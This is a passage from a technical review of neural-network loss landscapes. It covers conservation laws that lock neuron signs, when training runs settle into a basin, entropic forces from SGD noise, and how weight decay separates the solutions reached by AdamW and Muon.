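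The separation at width 2 is slight, however. Starting from the solution with a right and a left neuron, we can turn the right neuron until it is about to respond at −√3, keeping its output at √3 fixed. We can then gradually increase its output at −√3 and reduce the left neuron's to match, until the right neuron is flat and the left neuron has vanished. The predictions at both data points stay at 0.95 throughout. The penalised loss rises from 0.0975 to about 0.105 because the weights briefly have to be larger, then falls back. The separation therefore comes from the penalty, and allowing the loss to rise by 8% reconnects the solutions.

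When Kim and colleagues trained such networks by gradient descent at widths 3 and 5, some runs found different members of the continuous family and others stopped at a local minimum. Training can therefore miss the optimal solutions even when they form a connected set. Fewer runs got stuck at width 5 than at width 3.

### When only the order can differ

Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, study the much simpler case of two-layer ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs and no biases, trained with squared error on data with both positive and negative inputs. Each neuron responds on only one side of zero, so the network computes one straight line for positive inputs and another for negative ones. The data determine the best slope on each side, so all optimal networks compute the same function.

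A network needs at least two neurons to fit |x|, because one neuron cannot produce both slopes. With two neurons and no penalty, the optimal set has exactly two components, and swapping the neurons turns one into the other. With three or more neurons, the set is connected. A moderate penalty shrinks each component at width 2 to a single point, because rescaling the weights now changes the loss, but the optimal set is still connected from width 3 onwards.

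In the two-point example, the biases give the network a second way to fit the data. A neuron with a bias in effect receives the two-dimensional input (x, 1), which makes the flat neuron possible. Eshima and Yamada note that their simple result does not extend to higher-dimensional inputs.

They also tested whether training reaches the optimum of the penalised loss. If the penalty is strong enough, the only optimum is the network with all weights at zero. In their experiments, SGD with strong weight decay collapsed to this solution, but AdamW did not. AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, so a theorem about the minima of the penalised loss does not necessarily describe where AdamW ends up.

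### Why extra parameters are not enough

Extra parameters add dimensions to the zero-loss set, but its dimension and connectedness can change independently. In Eshima and Yamada's networks, for large enough width m, the optimal set has dimension 2m − 2 without a penalty and m − 2 with one. At width 1,000, the penalty removes 1,000 of the 1,998 dimensions, but the set stays connected. The construction of Kuditipudi and colleagues has thousands more weights than examples, yet its zero-loss set is disconnected.

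The connectivity proofs require spare neurons, and a network can have many spare weights without having a spare neuron. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with ten target numbers each, or 500,000 constraints. Each hidden neuron has 3,072 input weights, a bias and ten output weights, so a two-layer network has more parameters than constraints once it has 163 hidden neurons. But the responses of 163 neurons to 50,000 images can easily be linearly independent, in which case adjusting the output weights of the other neurons cannot make up for switching one off. The number of examples guarantees a redundant neuron only when the network has more than 50,000 hidden neurons.

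The zero-loss set can be connected even when the neurons' responses are linearly independent, because the input weights can move too. In the two-point example, the right and left neurons have independent responses, yet without a penalty a zero-loss path leads from them to the flat neuron. Between 163 and 50,000 neurons, whether such a path exists depends on the data and on which solutions one wants to connect.

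## How initialisation limits which solutions can be reached

Even if a zero-loss path connects two solutions, training may be unable to follow it, or to reach the zero-loss set at all. In a ReLU network, gradient descent with very small steps keeps one quantity constant for each hidden neuron. The random starting weights determine these quantities and so limit which weights training can reach.

### A conserved number for each neuron

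Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, so that each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss. Consider a hidden neuron with input weights w and a single output weight a. Let rᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output on example i, and let v be the sum of rᵢxᵢ over the examples on which the neuron is switched on. By the chain rule,

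dw/dt = −a·v and da/dt = −w·v

Now define c as the squared norm of the input weights minus the square of the output weight:

c = ‖w‖² − a²

Its rate of change is

dc/dt = −2a(w·v) + 2a(w·v) = 0

The two terms cancel for any v, so c stays constant for every data set and every loss that depends only on the network's outputs. A bias counts as one more input weight, and in a network with several outputs, a² becomes the sum of the squared output weights. The law follows from the rescaling symmetry, because rescaling a neuron leaves the loss unchanged and the gradient therefore has no component in the rescaling direction.

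If c is negative, then a² = ‖w‖² + |c|, so a² is never smaller than |c|. The output weight a therefore can't pass through zero and keeps its initial sign, and we call the neuron locked. If c is positive, the input weights can't all be zero, but a can pass through zero. If c = 0, a is zero only when w is zero too, and a changes at a rate of at most ‖v‖|a|, so it slows down as it shrinks and never reaches zero in finite time.

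### A neuron that cannot learn

Gradient flow can fail to fit even one training example with a single neuron, a·ReLU(w·x), if the weights start in the wrong place. With x = 1, y = 1 and half the squared error as the loss, any positive a and w with aw = 1 fit perfectly. If training starts from a = −1 and w = 0.2, the output is −0.2, and gradient flow raises it by pushing both weights towards zero. Until w reaches 0, c = w² − a² stays at its initial value of 0.04 − 1 = −0.96, so a is −√0.96 ≈ −0.98 when w gets there. The neuron then switches off and both gradients vanish, which leaves the output at 0 and the loss at ½.

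Because of the rescaling symmetry, we can start from the same function with a different c. Multiplying w by 5 and dividing a by 5 gives a = −0.2 and w = 1, and training from these values succeeds.

| Start (a, w) | Initial output | c | End (a, w) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.2) | −0.2 | −0.96 | (−0.98, 0) | ½ |
| (−0.2, 1) | −0.2 | 0.96 | (0.79, 1.26) | 0 |

*Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding* (Gadhikar and Burkholz, 2024) analyses a similar neuron with c = 0 that has to learn ReLU(x) from noisy data. It succeeds only if a and w both start positive. With more than one input, the input weights can change sign during training, but the output weight still cannot, at least for noise-free Gaussian data and moderately small initial weights.

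### Counting the pieces

In *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024) describe the set of all points that satisfy the conservation laws for a given initialisation. They call it the invariant set because gradient flow never leaves it. Each hidden neuron's conservation law is a quadratic equation in that neuron's weights, so its solutions form a quadric surface. Hidden neurons in a two-layer network share no weights, so any point on one surface can be combined with any point on another, and the invariant set is the product of these surfaces.

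With two inputs and one output, a neuron with positive c has a hyperboloid in one piece. A neuron with negative c has a hyperboloid in two pieces, one with a positive and the other with a negative. Each locked neuron doubles the number of components of the product:

| Inputs | Outputs | Components of the invariant set |
|---|---|---|
| Several | Several | 1 |
| Several | One | 2 to the number of neurons with c < 0 |
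| One | Several | 2 to the number of neurons with c > 0 |
| One | One | 2 to the number of neurons with c ≠ 0 |

Adding a second output lets an output weight change sign, because it can pass through zero while the other grows to compensate. Adding biases similarly removes the splits caused by having a single input.

Many of these components contain the same functions. Reordering the neurons and rescaling them to restore the original values of c turns any pattern of locked signs into any other with the same number of positive signs. With k locked neurons, that number can range from 0 to k, so only k + 1 components differ by more than reordering and rescaling. For ten locked neurons, the count falls from 1,024 to 11.

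Nurisso and colleagues tested the effect on a network with two hidden neurons and no biases, trained to compute −(x₁ + x₂) for inputs between 0 and 1. They rescaled the initial neurons to set c to −0.1 or 0.1. A step size of 0.01 kept c within 1% of its initial value. When both neurons had negative c and positive output weights, those weights could not change sign. The network could therefore never output a negative number, and its mean squared error could not fall below about 1.17, the error from always outputting zero. When one of the two neurons had positive c, its output weight changed sign and the network learned the function.

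They then trained networks with two to nine hidden neurons to classify breast tumours, using 100 random starts for every possible number of unlocked neurons. The average test loss fell as the number of unlocked neurons rose. The loss depended on this number rather than on the fraction of the layer that was unlocked, so a wider network can have more locked neurons and still reach a similar loss.

### How often neurons lock

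These experiments set c by hand, but standard initialisation schemes rarely produce negative values. Kaiming initialisation draws the input weights with variance 2/d for d inputs, and the output weights with variance 2/m for m hidden neurons, so on average ‖w‖² is 2 and a² is only 2/m. Xavier initialisation uses the variances 2/(d + m) and 2/(1 + m). Nurisso and colleagues derive the probability that at least one neuron is locked, which is negligible under both schemes when the width and the number of inputs are large. For 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, their formulas give a probability far below one in a billion.

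With few inputs, ‖w‖² varies more and is sometimes close to zero, so the probability of at least one locked neuron grows with width. For two inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the formulas give a probability of 63% under Kaiming initialisation and near certainty under Xavier. Most neurons are still free on average, since the expected number of locked neurons is about one under Kaiming and 29 under Xavier. The locked neurons also start with a mixture of signs. Even if all m neurons were locked, the chance that every output weight had the same wrong sign would be 2⁻ᵐ, or about 0.1% for ten neurons.

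### Bottlenecks in deeper networks

In a deeper network, a weight between two hidden neurons is an output weight of one and an input weight of the other, so the invariant set is no longer a simple product. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to any ReLU network whose connections form no loops, including those with skip connections. For each hidden neuron, the sum of squared incoming weights minus the sum of squared outgoing weights stays constant. The squared weights are like water flowing through pipes, with each neuron adding or removing a fixed amount.

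A weight has to pass through zero to change sign, which momentarily removes that connection from the network. The invariant set is connected exactly when the remaining weights can still satisfy all the equations after any single connection is removed. Removing a connection can make the equations impossible to satisfy only at a bottleneck neuron, which has just one incoming or just one outgoing connection. A fully connected network with several inputs, several outputs and at least two neurons in every hidden layer has no bottlenecks. Its invariant set is therefore connected for every initialisation, so a ten-class image classifier of this kind has no output weights locked to their initial sign.

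If such a network has a single output instead, every neuron in the last hidden layer is a bottleneck. If it also has several inputs, the invariant set is connected if and only if none of these neurons has negative c, regardless of the earlier layers.

In irregular networks, a neuron can be locked even though its own c is positive. Nurisso and colleagues built a network in which two hidden neurons, with c = −5 and c = 1, could reach the output only through a third with c = 3. Adding the three equations cancels the weights inside the group and leaves

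(squared weights entering the group) − (squared output weight) = −1

The absolute value of the output weight therefore cannot fall below 1. When the weight started positive, the network failed to learn −(x₁ + x₂). Increasing the initial value of one incoming weight raised the sum of the three values of c to 1, and the network then learned the function.

The same failure occurred in a ten-layer network with half a million parameters trained to add two numbers, and in smaller networks trained to sort handwritten digits into low and high or to tell cats from dogs. In each case, training got stuck when the last hidden layer had negative c and its output weights all had an unsuitable sign. Changing only the initial output weights made training succeed. These initialisations are again artificial, but they show that depth and real data do not remove the problem.

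### A different set from the zero-loss set

The invariant set can be disconnected even when the zero-loss set is connected. In the one-neuron example, the perfect solutions form a single curve, aw = 1 with both weights positive, because ReLU removes the second branch that a linear neuron would have. The invariant set for c = −0.96 has two components, and only the one with positive a meets this curve, at a ≈ 1.26 and w ≈ 0.79.

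No loss barrier separates the point where training gets stuck from a zero-loss solution. With w at 0, we can raise a from −0.98 to 1 without changing the output, then raise w to 1, which lowers the loss from ½ to zero. The loss never rises along this path, but gradient flow doesn't take it because the first stretch is flat.

Zero-loss solutions can also be disconnected within a connected invariant set. In the data sets of Kuditipudi and colleagues, a ReLU network with one output has two perfect solutions in separate components of the zero-loss set. We can rescale the neurons of both solutions to have c = 1, giving any idle neuron an input-weight norm of 1 and an output weight of 0. Because every c is positive, the invariant set is connected. It contains both rescaled solutions, but no zero-loss path joins them.

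Two independent runs almost never share the same values of c, so they lie on different invariant sets from the start. This doesn't separate their solutions within the zero-loss set, because gradual rescaling can change c without changing the loss. A conservation law therefore limits where one run can go, but it can't be used to show that no zero-loss path exists, which is the strongest of the three claims about separation.

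### Weight decay and larger steps

L2 weight decay of strength λ adds −λw to dw/dt and −λa to da/dt. The conserved number then obeys

dc/dt = −2λc, so c(t) = c(0)·e^(−2λt)

Its size shrinks but its sign never changes, and a locked neuron stays locked at every finite time. Weight decay does not help in the one-neuron example. Once w reaches 0, a also shrinks towards 0 and the loss stays at ½.

Finite steps do break the law. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes c to

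c + η²·(a²‖v‖² − (w·v)²)

Since (w·v)² is at most ‖w‖²‖v‖², the change is at least −cη²‖v‖². Every step with non-zero v therefore raises a negative c, and with several inputs it can raise c above zero and unlock the neuron. The formula also holds for stochastic gradient descent, with v computed from the current batch. Noise keeps v from vanishing near a solution, so c can continue to drift there. The drift per step is proportional to η², so it is slow when η is small.

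With only one input, the formula reduces to multiplying c by 1 − η²v². A very large step could reverse the sign of c, but plain gradient descent still fails at every step size for the neuron that starts from a = −1 and w = 0.2. As long as |a| is larger than w, any step big enough to make a positive also makes w negative, which switches the neuron off.

Training with a large step size η often reaches the edge of stability, where the sharpest curvature of the loss is close to 2/η and the weights oscillate from step to step. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, study the average path of the weights in this regime. For a product of two weights without ReLU, they show that the oscillations shrink the difference between the squared weights but preserve its sign. The difference stops changing once the oscillations die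 out, generally before it reaches zero. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) likewise finds that oscillations in a two-factor model reduce the imbalance between the factors and move the weights towards flatter minima.

In ReLU networks with three hidden neurons, Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis found that the conserved numbers of individual neurons drifted in both directions. Their formula predicted the drift accurately while the activation patterns stayed fixed, but in full training runs the oscillations crossed an activation boundary in fewer than ten steps. The sign guarantee from the two-weight model therefore does not hold for these networks.

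A small violation of the law may also be too weak to let a neuron's output weight change sign. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, trained a single neuron with five inputs from 100 random starts with c = 0. When the output weight began with the wrong sign, gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 or 0.01 never corrected it. When they wrote each weight as a product of two trainable numbers, which speeds up the output weight relative to the input weights, training corrected the sign every time. This change alters how training moves through the set of functions the neuron can compute, but not the set itself. *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization* (2025) instead modifies the optimizer to obtain sign changes in a one-neuron network.

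### Momentum and Adam

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024) prove in *Keep the Momentum* that a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons has m independent conservation laws under gradient flow and none with momentum, even if the laws may depend on the weights' speeds and on time. Training can still get trapped without an exact law. If the one-neuron example starts from rest with momentum, the gap between |a| and w only widens while the neuron is on, so w still reaches zero first. Momentum then carries w further below zero, where the neuron stays off.

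*Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) studies a simplified version of Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, in which every weight moves at the same constant speed, opposite to the sign of its gradient. A single linear neuron with one input and one output then conserves |w| − |a| instead of w² − a². A ReLU neuron behaves like a linear one while it is on, so the example again gets stuck, this time at w = 0 and a = −0.8. For larger two-layer linear networks, numerical searches found no conservation law. Under gradient flow with c = 0, a keeps its sign because the weights slow down near zero, but under Adam they need not slow down. A neuron can therefore still get stuck in the smallest case, but the theory gives no reason to expect locked signs in a wide network trained with Adam.

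*Neural Mechanics* (2020) shows that conservation laws can still be useful in large networks even when they no longer hold exactly. It derives equations for how weight decay, momentum, noise and finite steps change the quantities that would otherwise be conserved, and tests them in experiments. For a VGG-16 with batch normalisation trained on small photographs, the equations describe 12,751 combinations of weights.

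The signs of weights matter in large networks, though most of them are free to change. Gadhikar and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, using methods that remove 90% of the weights during training. With one of these methods, the network reached 74.7% accuracy. When they retrained the remaining connections with the learned signs but new random magnitudes, accuracy was 74.9%. Keeping the magnitudes but drawing new signs gave 70.9%, little better than the 70.6% from a completely random start.

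About half of the weights changed sign between initialisation and the end of the original training, so the final signs were almost unrelated to the initial ones. Most of these changes came in the first ten epochs (passes through the data). Small disturbances can also still send a run to a different basin early in training.

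## When the basin is settled, and why noise keeps a network there

Two training runs that start from identical weights can end in different basins. SGD draws batches in a random order, and image classifiers usually also train on randomly altered images, such as cropped or flipped ones (data augmentation). This noise differs between runs, so their weights drift apart. Whether a barrier separates the trained networks depends largely on how early in training the noise begins to differ.

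### Copying a network partway through training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested this in four steps:

1. Train a network for k steps from random initial weights.
2. Copy it, and finish training the two copies with different data orders and augmentation.
3. Measure the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the finished copies.
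4. Subtract the average error of the two copies from the highest error on the line.

The copies counted as linearly connected if the result, averaged over nine combinations of initial weights and data orders, was below 2 percentage points. With a larger k, the copies share more of their training. After the smallest k at which they end up connected, the noise no longer determines which basin the network reaches.

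At k = 0, only LeNet passed, a small network for MNIST. For the larger networks, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing, although both copies had started from the same weights. All of them passed from some later point, as measured on test data:

| Network and data | Copies connected from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Initialisation | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
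| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

The two ImageNet figures are less firm than the others. When Frankle and colleagues measured training error, ResNet-50 passed later, and Inception-v3 did not pass at any k they tried.

Copies made later also have less time to separate, which could produce the same pattern. To check this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule after copying ResNet-20 and VGG-16 at step k, and trained the copies for the full number of steps regardless of k. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original runs, so they depend on the network's state at step k rather than on the training time remaining.

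Networks can settle earlier after losing most of their weights. Frankle and colleagues fully trained each network, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their values at step k and repeated the test. Copies of the sparse ResNet-50 were connected from epoch 5 and those of the sparse Inception-v3 from epoch 6. The sparse networks could match the accuracy of the full ones only from about the point where their copies became connected. When Frankle and colleagues removed weights at random instead, the copies of the larger networks never became connected.

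This test checks only straight lines. Frankle and colleagues expected curved low-loss paths to join all their networks, including the copies made at k = 0.

### How small a change is enough

In the copying test, the noise differs between the copies until the end of training, so the test does not show how large a disturbance must be to change the basin. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this noise in *The Butterfly Effect*. Their two copies see the same batches in the same order, and the computation is fully deterministic. The only difference is a single change to one copy's weights at a chosen step. The paper gives the size of this change relative to the size of the initial weights.

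For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a change of 0.01% at initialisation reliably led to a large barrier between the original and changed networks at the end of training. The direction of the change hardly mattered at this stage. Changing a single weight was also enough. That change is smaller than the numerical noise of ordinary hardware, so even repeating a run with the same random seed could lead to a different basin.

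The sensitivity falls quickly during training. When Kwok and colleagues made the same changes 0.5% of the way through, while the learning rate was still rising, the barriers were much lower. Halfway through training, only a change of about 10% still produced a barrier. Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, unlike small differences in the chaotic systems that the name "butterfly effect" comes from.

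Reordering neurons does not seem to explain these barriers. Weight matching did not lower them, and the copies also differed in how their last layers represented the images. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies probably learn different functions. This is likely but not certain, because weight matching sometimes misses alignments that a search that uses more compute finds.

A longer learning-rate warm-up and a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but combining them did not remove the barrier for changes made at initialisation. Networks trained with AdamW without weight decay were less stable than those trained with SGD. The main text and appendix of *The Butterfly Effect* are inconsistent on whether larger batches and weight decay help or hurt stability.

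Language models may settle early too. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained small GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch, using AdamW. At step 200 of 9,536, about 2% of the way through training, they replaced one of the 256 text sequences in the batch with an unusual one. They then compared each finished model with a twin that had the same seed and no replacement. The two were 44.1% as far apart as models with different seeds, but the barrier between them was only 3.0% as high. The replacement therefore moved the model a long way without taking it out of its basin. However, Speck and Shepard tested only this one step, and replacing a single sequence disturbs training much less than changing the data order for the rest of the run, so their result doesn't show that the models would also have passed Frankle and colleagues' test at step 200.

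### Noise can postpone the choice

Besides pushing runs apart, noise can move a single run between valleys before it settles. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tracked this in small networks trained on MNIST. At many points during an SGD run, they copied the network and finished training the copy without noise, computing each gradient on the whole training set. Each copy descends into the valley the run occupied when the copy was made.

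Yang and colleagues judged whether two copies had reached the same solution by comparing which test images each one misclassified. Copies taken early in the run could reach quite different solutions. Copies taken after a certain time, which they call the freezing time, all made similar mistakes. Among copies taken before the freezing time, later ones reached flatter solutions with lower test loss, so the run had been moving towards flatter valleys.

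They repeated the experiment with learning rates η from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes B from 10 to 500, running each setting 20 times from the same initial weights. The noise in SGD grows with η/B, because larger steps amplify the random part of each gradient and smaller batches make the gradient less accurate. Networks trained with a larger η/B took longer to freeze, even after allowing for step size. Their final solutions were also more spread out and, on average, flatter.

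Yang and colleagues explain this with a two-valley model. As training proceeds in the model, the valleys become flatter, which weakens the noise, and the barrier between them grows. Both changes make the network less likely to cross, until it stays in one valley. Their freezing time need not match the k of Frankle and colleagues, because two networks can make similar mistakes and still have a barrier between them.

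### Fine-tunes of one pretrained model

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained network further on a new task. All fine-tunes of one model share its whole pretraining, so they resemble copies made at a very large k. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When they started from the later pretraining checkpoints, the barrier rounded to 0.00 after changes of up to 1% of the initial weights. In the opposite direction, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the barrier was at most 0.01.

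In the first of these experiments, the copies ended about 40 units apart whether the initial change was 0.001% or 1%, and no barrier formed between them in either case. The final distance between two networks is therefore a poor guide to whether they share a basin.

Several experiments from November 2026 gave similar results for larger pretrained models. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, fine-tuned all the weights of a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions. On the line between two fine-tunes with different seeds, accuracy fell from 92.6% at both ends to 91.9% at the lowest point, or about five questions out of 743. For a second pair, trained with some of the answer options renamed, the dip was 0.1 points, within measurement error.

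The two networks in a pair were noticeably different. Fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.44% of their norm, and fine-tunes with different seeds were 0.47% apart, slightly further from each other than from the starting model. The first pair disagreed on 8.3% of test decisions, and the network halfway between them disagreed with each about half as often. Khan and colleagues also averaged four fine-tunes with different seeds, and the average was about as accurate as the individual networks.

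*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports low loss on the lines between fine-tunes of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each run used SGD with a different seed and a different tiny training set, which is a harder test than changing the seed alone. On average, the best point on a line had a test loss about 0.07 lower than the better of its two endpoints.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, kept the weights of 18 language models fixed and trained only one extra vector per layer to produce behaviours such as answering in French or in bullet points. They then examined 369 lines between trained vectors. When the vectors had been trained with different seeds, even the worst point on the line typically kept all of the improvement from training. This is weaker evidence about full fine-tuning, because the vectors contain far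 fewer parameters than the models and Gröger and colleagues measured behaviour instead of loss.

However, networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are not always connected. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of five tasks, the last checkpoint led to the highest barriers. More pretraining also made fine-tuning on mathematics problems less stable for OLMo, a language model with a billion parameters. Kwok and colleagues suspect that models become brittle when they fit their pretraining data too closely.

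Long further training can also take a model out of its original basin. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) measures the loss along straight lines between related language models. In four model families, models that had only been post-trained, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant, stayed connected. But two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B with continued pretraining, one for code and one for mathematics, had large barriers. In Llama-3.2-1B, moving most layers along the line produced no barrier, but moving the last layer produced one of about 2.8.

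### A force without a slope

A straight-line barrier cannot explain why training stays in its basin when a curved low-loss path leads out of it. Di Carlo and colleagues attribute this to an entropic barrier, a stretch of the path where the loss surface curves more sharply. They illustrate the mechanism with a particle that moves in a two-dimensional loss

V(x, y) = ½·g(y)·x²

where g(y) is always positive. The line x = 0 is the floor of a valley, and the loss there is zero for every y. The function g(y) is the curvature across the valley, so the valley is narrow where g is large and wide where g is small. Without noise, a particle on the floor stays where it is.

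Now add random kicks of strength T, which physicists call the temperature. In SGD, T is roughly proportional to η/B. The force along the valley follows in three steps:

1. **Across the valley,** the particle obeys dx/dt = −g(y)·x + noise. The slope pulls it back to the floor and the kicks drive it away. If x changes much faster than y, its distribution settles into a bell curve with variance T/g(y).
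2. **Along the valley,** it obeys dy/dt = −½·g′(y)·x² + noise. Since x² is positive on both sides of the floor, the slope always pushes the particle towards smaller g, where the valley is wider.
3. **Average over x.** Replacing x² by its average, T/g(y), gives

dy/dt = −½·T·g′(y)/g(y) + noise

This is the motion of a particle in an effective potential ½·T·ln g(y). Di Carlo and colleagues write T·ln g(y), which omits the factor ½ from V. The factor changes the strength of the force but not its direction.

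The force moves the particle toward the wide parts of the valley because they contain more low-loss points, not because the average loss is lower there. The average loss across the valley is ½·g(y) times the average of x², which equals ½·T at every y. Physicists call such a force entropic, and it disappears when T is zero.

The same thing happens on the zero-loss curve aw = 1. For the loss (aw − 1)², the curvature across the curve is 2(a² + w²), which is about 32 at (4, ¼) and 4 at (1, 1). Noise of equal strength in all directions would therefore push a network from the first point towards the second, even though the loss is zero all along the curve.

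In the long run, the chance of finding the particle near a given y is proportional to 1/√g(y). Doubling the curvature in one direction makes a place 0.71 times as likely, which hardly keeps the particle out. But a network's curvature can rise in many directions, and the factors multiply. If the curvature doubles in 100 directions, the chance falls by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

This result does not depend on T. More noise helps a particle cross a loss barrier, but it doesn't make the particle more likely to be in the narrow part of this valley, because the force that pushes it back grows at the same rate as the noise.

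The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes real SGD noise as stronger in directions of high curvature, which usually strengthens the preference for flat regions, although some kinds of noise in the training labels can reverse it. Yang and colleagues also build this into their model. If we replace T in the valley above with σ·g(y), where σ is a constant, the variance of x becomes σ everywhere and the effective potential becomes ½·σ·g(y), which is proportional to the curvature instead of its logarithm.

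When the loss is squared error, plain SGD has no noise at a point that fits every example exactly, because each example's gradient is proportional to the error on that example. The entropic force therefore acts on networks near the zero-loss set but not on those exactly in it. Image classifiers trained with cross-entropy and data augmentation never fit their training data exactly, so some noise remains.

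### Measuring the force

To look for this effect in real networks, Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNet-16-4 classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and connected pairs of them with AutoNEB. Along each path, they estimated the curvature in the sharpest direction and the sum of the curvatures over all directions.

These paths had no loss barrier, and the loss in the middle was often lower than at the ends. The curvature, however, rose sharply away from both ends. For one pair, estimates of the curvature in many separate directions all rose together.

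The search itself might have caused this rise in curvature, because networks with lower loss, or trained with smaller steps, are often in sharper regions of the loss surface. Di Carlo and colleagues point out that the loss dropped only between the first pivot and the second, then stayed roughly constant while the curvature kept rising. The drop in loss is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise.

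They then placed a network partway along a path and trained it further. Ordinary SGD left the path, so they used a modified version that takes 15 normal steps and then moves the network back to the nearest point on the path. Moving it back after every step would have removed the effect, because the force arises only while the network is away from the valley floor.

The network drifted back to the nearer end of the path, and it took longer when it started farther from that end. On the last stretch it moved to higher loss, so the entropic force there was stronger than the slope of the loss. Smaller batches and larger learning rates brought it back faster, as the theory predicts. Di Carlo and colleagues measured time as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so larger steps alone do not account for the faster return. The return time grew roughly exponentially with batch size.

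Networks returned even faster with Adam or momentum than with plain SGD. This comparison is harder to interpret because the same learning rate produces steps of different effective sizes in different optimizers. For example, momentum at the common setting of 0.9 makes each gradient move the weights ten times as far in total. The faster return may partly reflect these larger steps rather than a stronger response to curvature.

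These experiments show a force along the path. But ordinary SGD moved away in other directions, so the experiments do not show that a network free to leave the path would return to the same end.

### Curvature after the loss barrier has gone

Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated the copying test with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, measuring both the loss and the curvature on the line between the finished copies. For each quantity, they divided the highest value on the line by the lowest. The loss varied more than the curvature when the copies shared only a few epochs of training. With more shared training, the loss became nearly flat, but the curvature still rose between the copies. ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 networks trained on CIFAR-100 gave similar results.

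Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that the slope of the loss leads a network into a low-loss region early in training, and that entropic forces later confine it to a smaller part of that region. The first claim fits the experiments of Frankle and colleagues. The second is less secure, because Di Carlo and colleagues inferred the force from a rise in curvature along the straight lines between trained networks and did not run their modified SGD on those lines.

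The paths may also be unrepresentative. AutoNEB searches for low loss without regard to curvature, so it could miss a flatter route between the same two networks. Curvature also rose on straight lines, so AutoNEB is less likely to have created the effect, but neither method samples all possible paths.

Curvature also depends on how one writes the network's weights. Every setting on the curve aw = 1 computes the same function, yet a path from (1, 1) to (4, ¼) and back has an entropic barrier. The rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks can change the curvature in the same way. Di Carlo and colleagues reply that SGD acts on the weights as they are, so the curvature in those weights governs its movement. That is a good reason to use the measurement to explain training, but an entropic barrier doesn't by itself show that the functions at its two ends differ.

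A network can still cross an entropic barrier, because every point on the path remains open to it and a long enough run of suitable kicks from the noise would take it across. When the rise in curvature is spread over many directions, the crossing may take far longer than any real training run. This supports the claim that training does not travel between the two solutions, even though they lie in the same component of a low-loss sublevel set.

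## How weight decay can put AdamW and Muon in different components

Noise can keep a network near one end of a low-loss path without removing the path. Two optimizers' solutions are most strongly separated when they lie in different components of the zero-loss set. Zhang and colleagues construct a data set on which AdamW and Muon reach solutions in different components. Weight decay causes this separation by limiting how large the weights can become. The two optimizers in effect limit different measures of size, so they can reach different solutions on the same data.

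### A limit of 1/λ

AdamW and Muon both shrink the weights separately from the gradient step. With step size η and weight decay λ, one step changes the weights θ to

θ′ = (1 − ηλ)·θ − η·u

where u is the update that the optimizer computes from the gradients. Suppose that the size of u, measured by some norm ‖·‖, is never more than 1. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so

‖θ′‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)·‖θ‖ + η

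Subtracting 1/λ from both sides gives

‖θ′‖ − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)·(‖θ‖ − 1/λ)

If ηλ is less than 1, weights that start above the limit of 1/λ lose at least a fraction ηλ of their excess over this limit at every step, and weights within the limit stay there. The argument does not involve the loss, so it also holds for noisy gradients.

The norm depends on the update. If a weight's gradient stays at some value g, AdamW's ratio of running averages is g/|g|, which is 1 or −1, so every weight moves by the same amount. The matching norm is the max norm, the largest absolute value of any weight, and the limit keeps every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ.

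Muon's update is a matrix whose singular values are all close to 1. The matching norm is the operator norm, which is the largest singular value, so Muon's limit is that no singular value of a weight matrix exceeds 1/λ. When λ = 1, both Muon's and AdamW's limits allow the two-by-two identity matrix, whose max norm and operator norm are both 1. Only AdamW's limit allows the two-by-two matrix filled with ones, which has a max norm of 1 but an operator norm of 2.

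*MuonGS* (2026) works out an example in which Muon goes all the way to its limit. The loss is e raised to the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so it always pays to lower those entries further. The matrix starts at −4 times the identity, with η = 0.04 and λ = 0.2. After t steps it is −b times the identity, where

b = 5 − 0.992ᵗ

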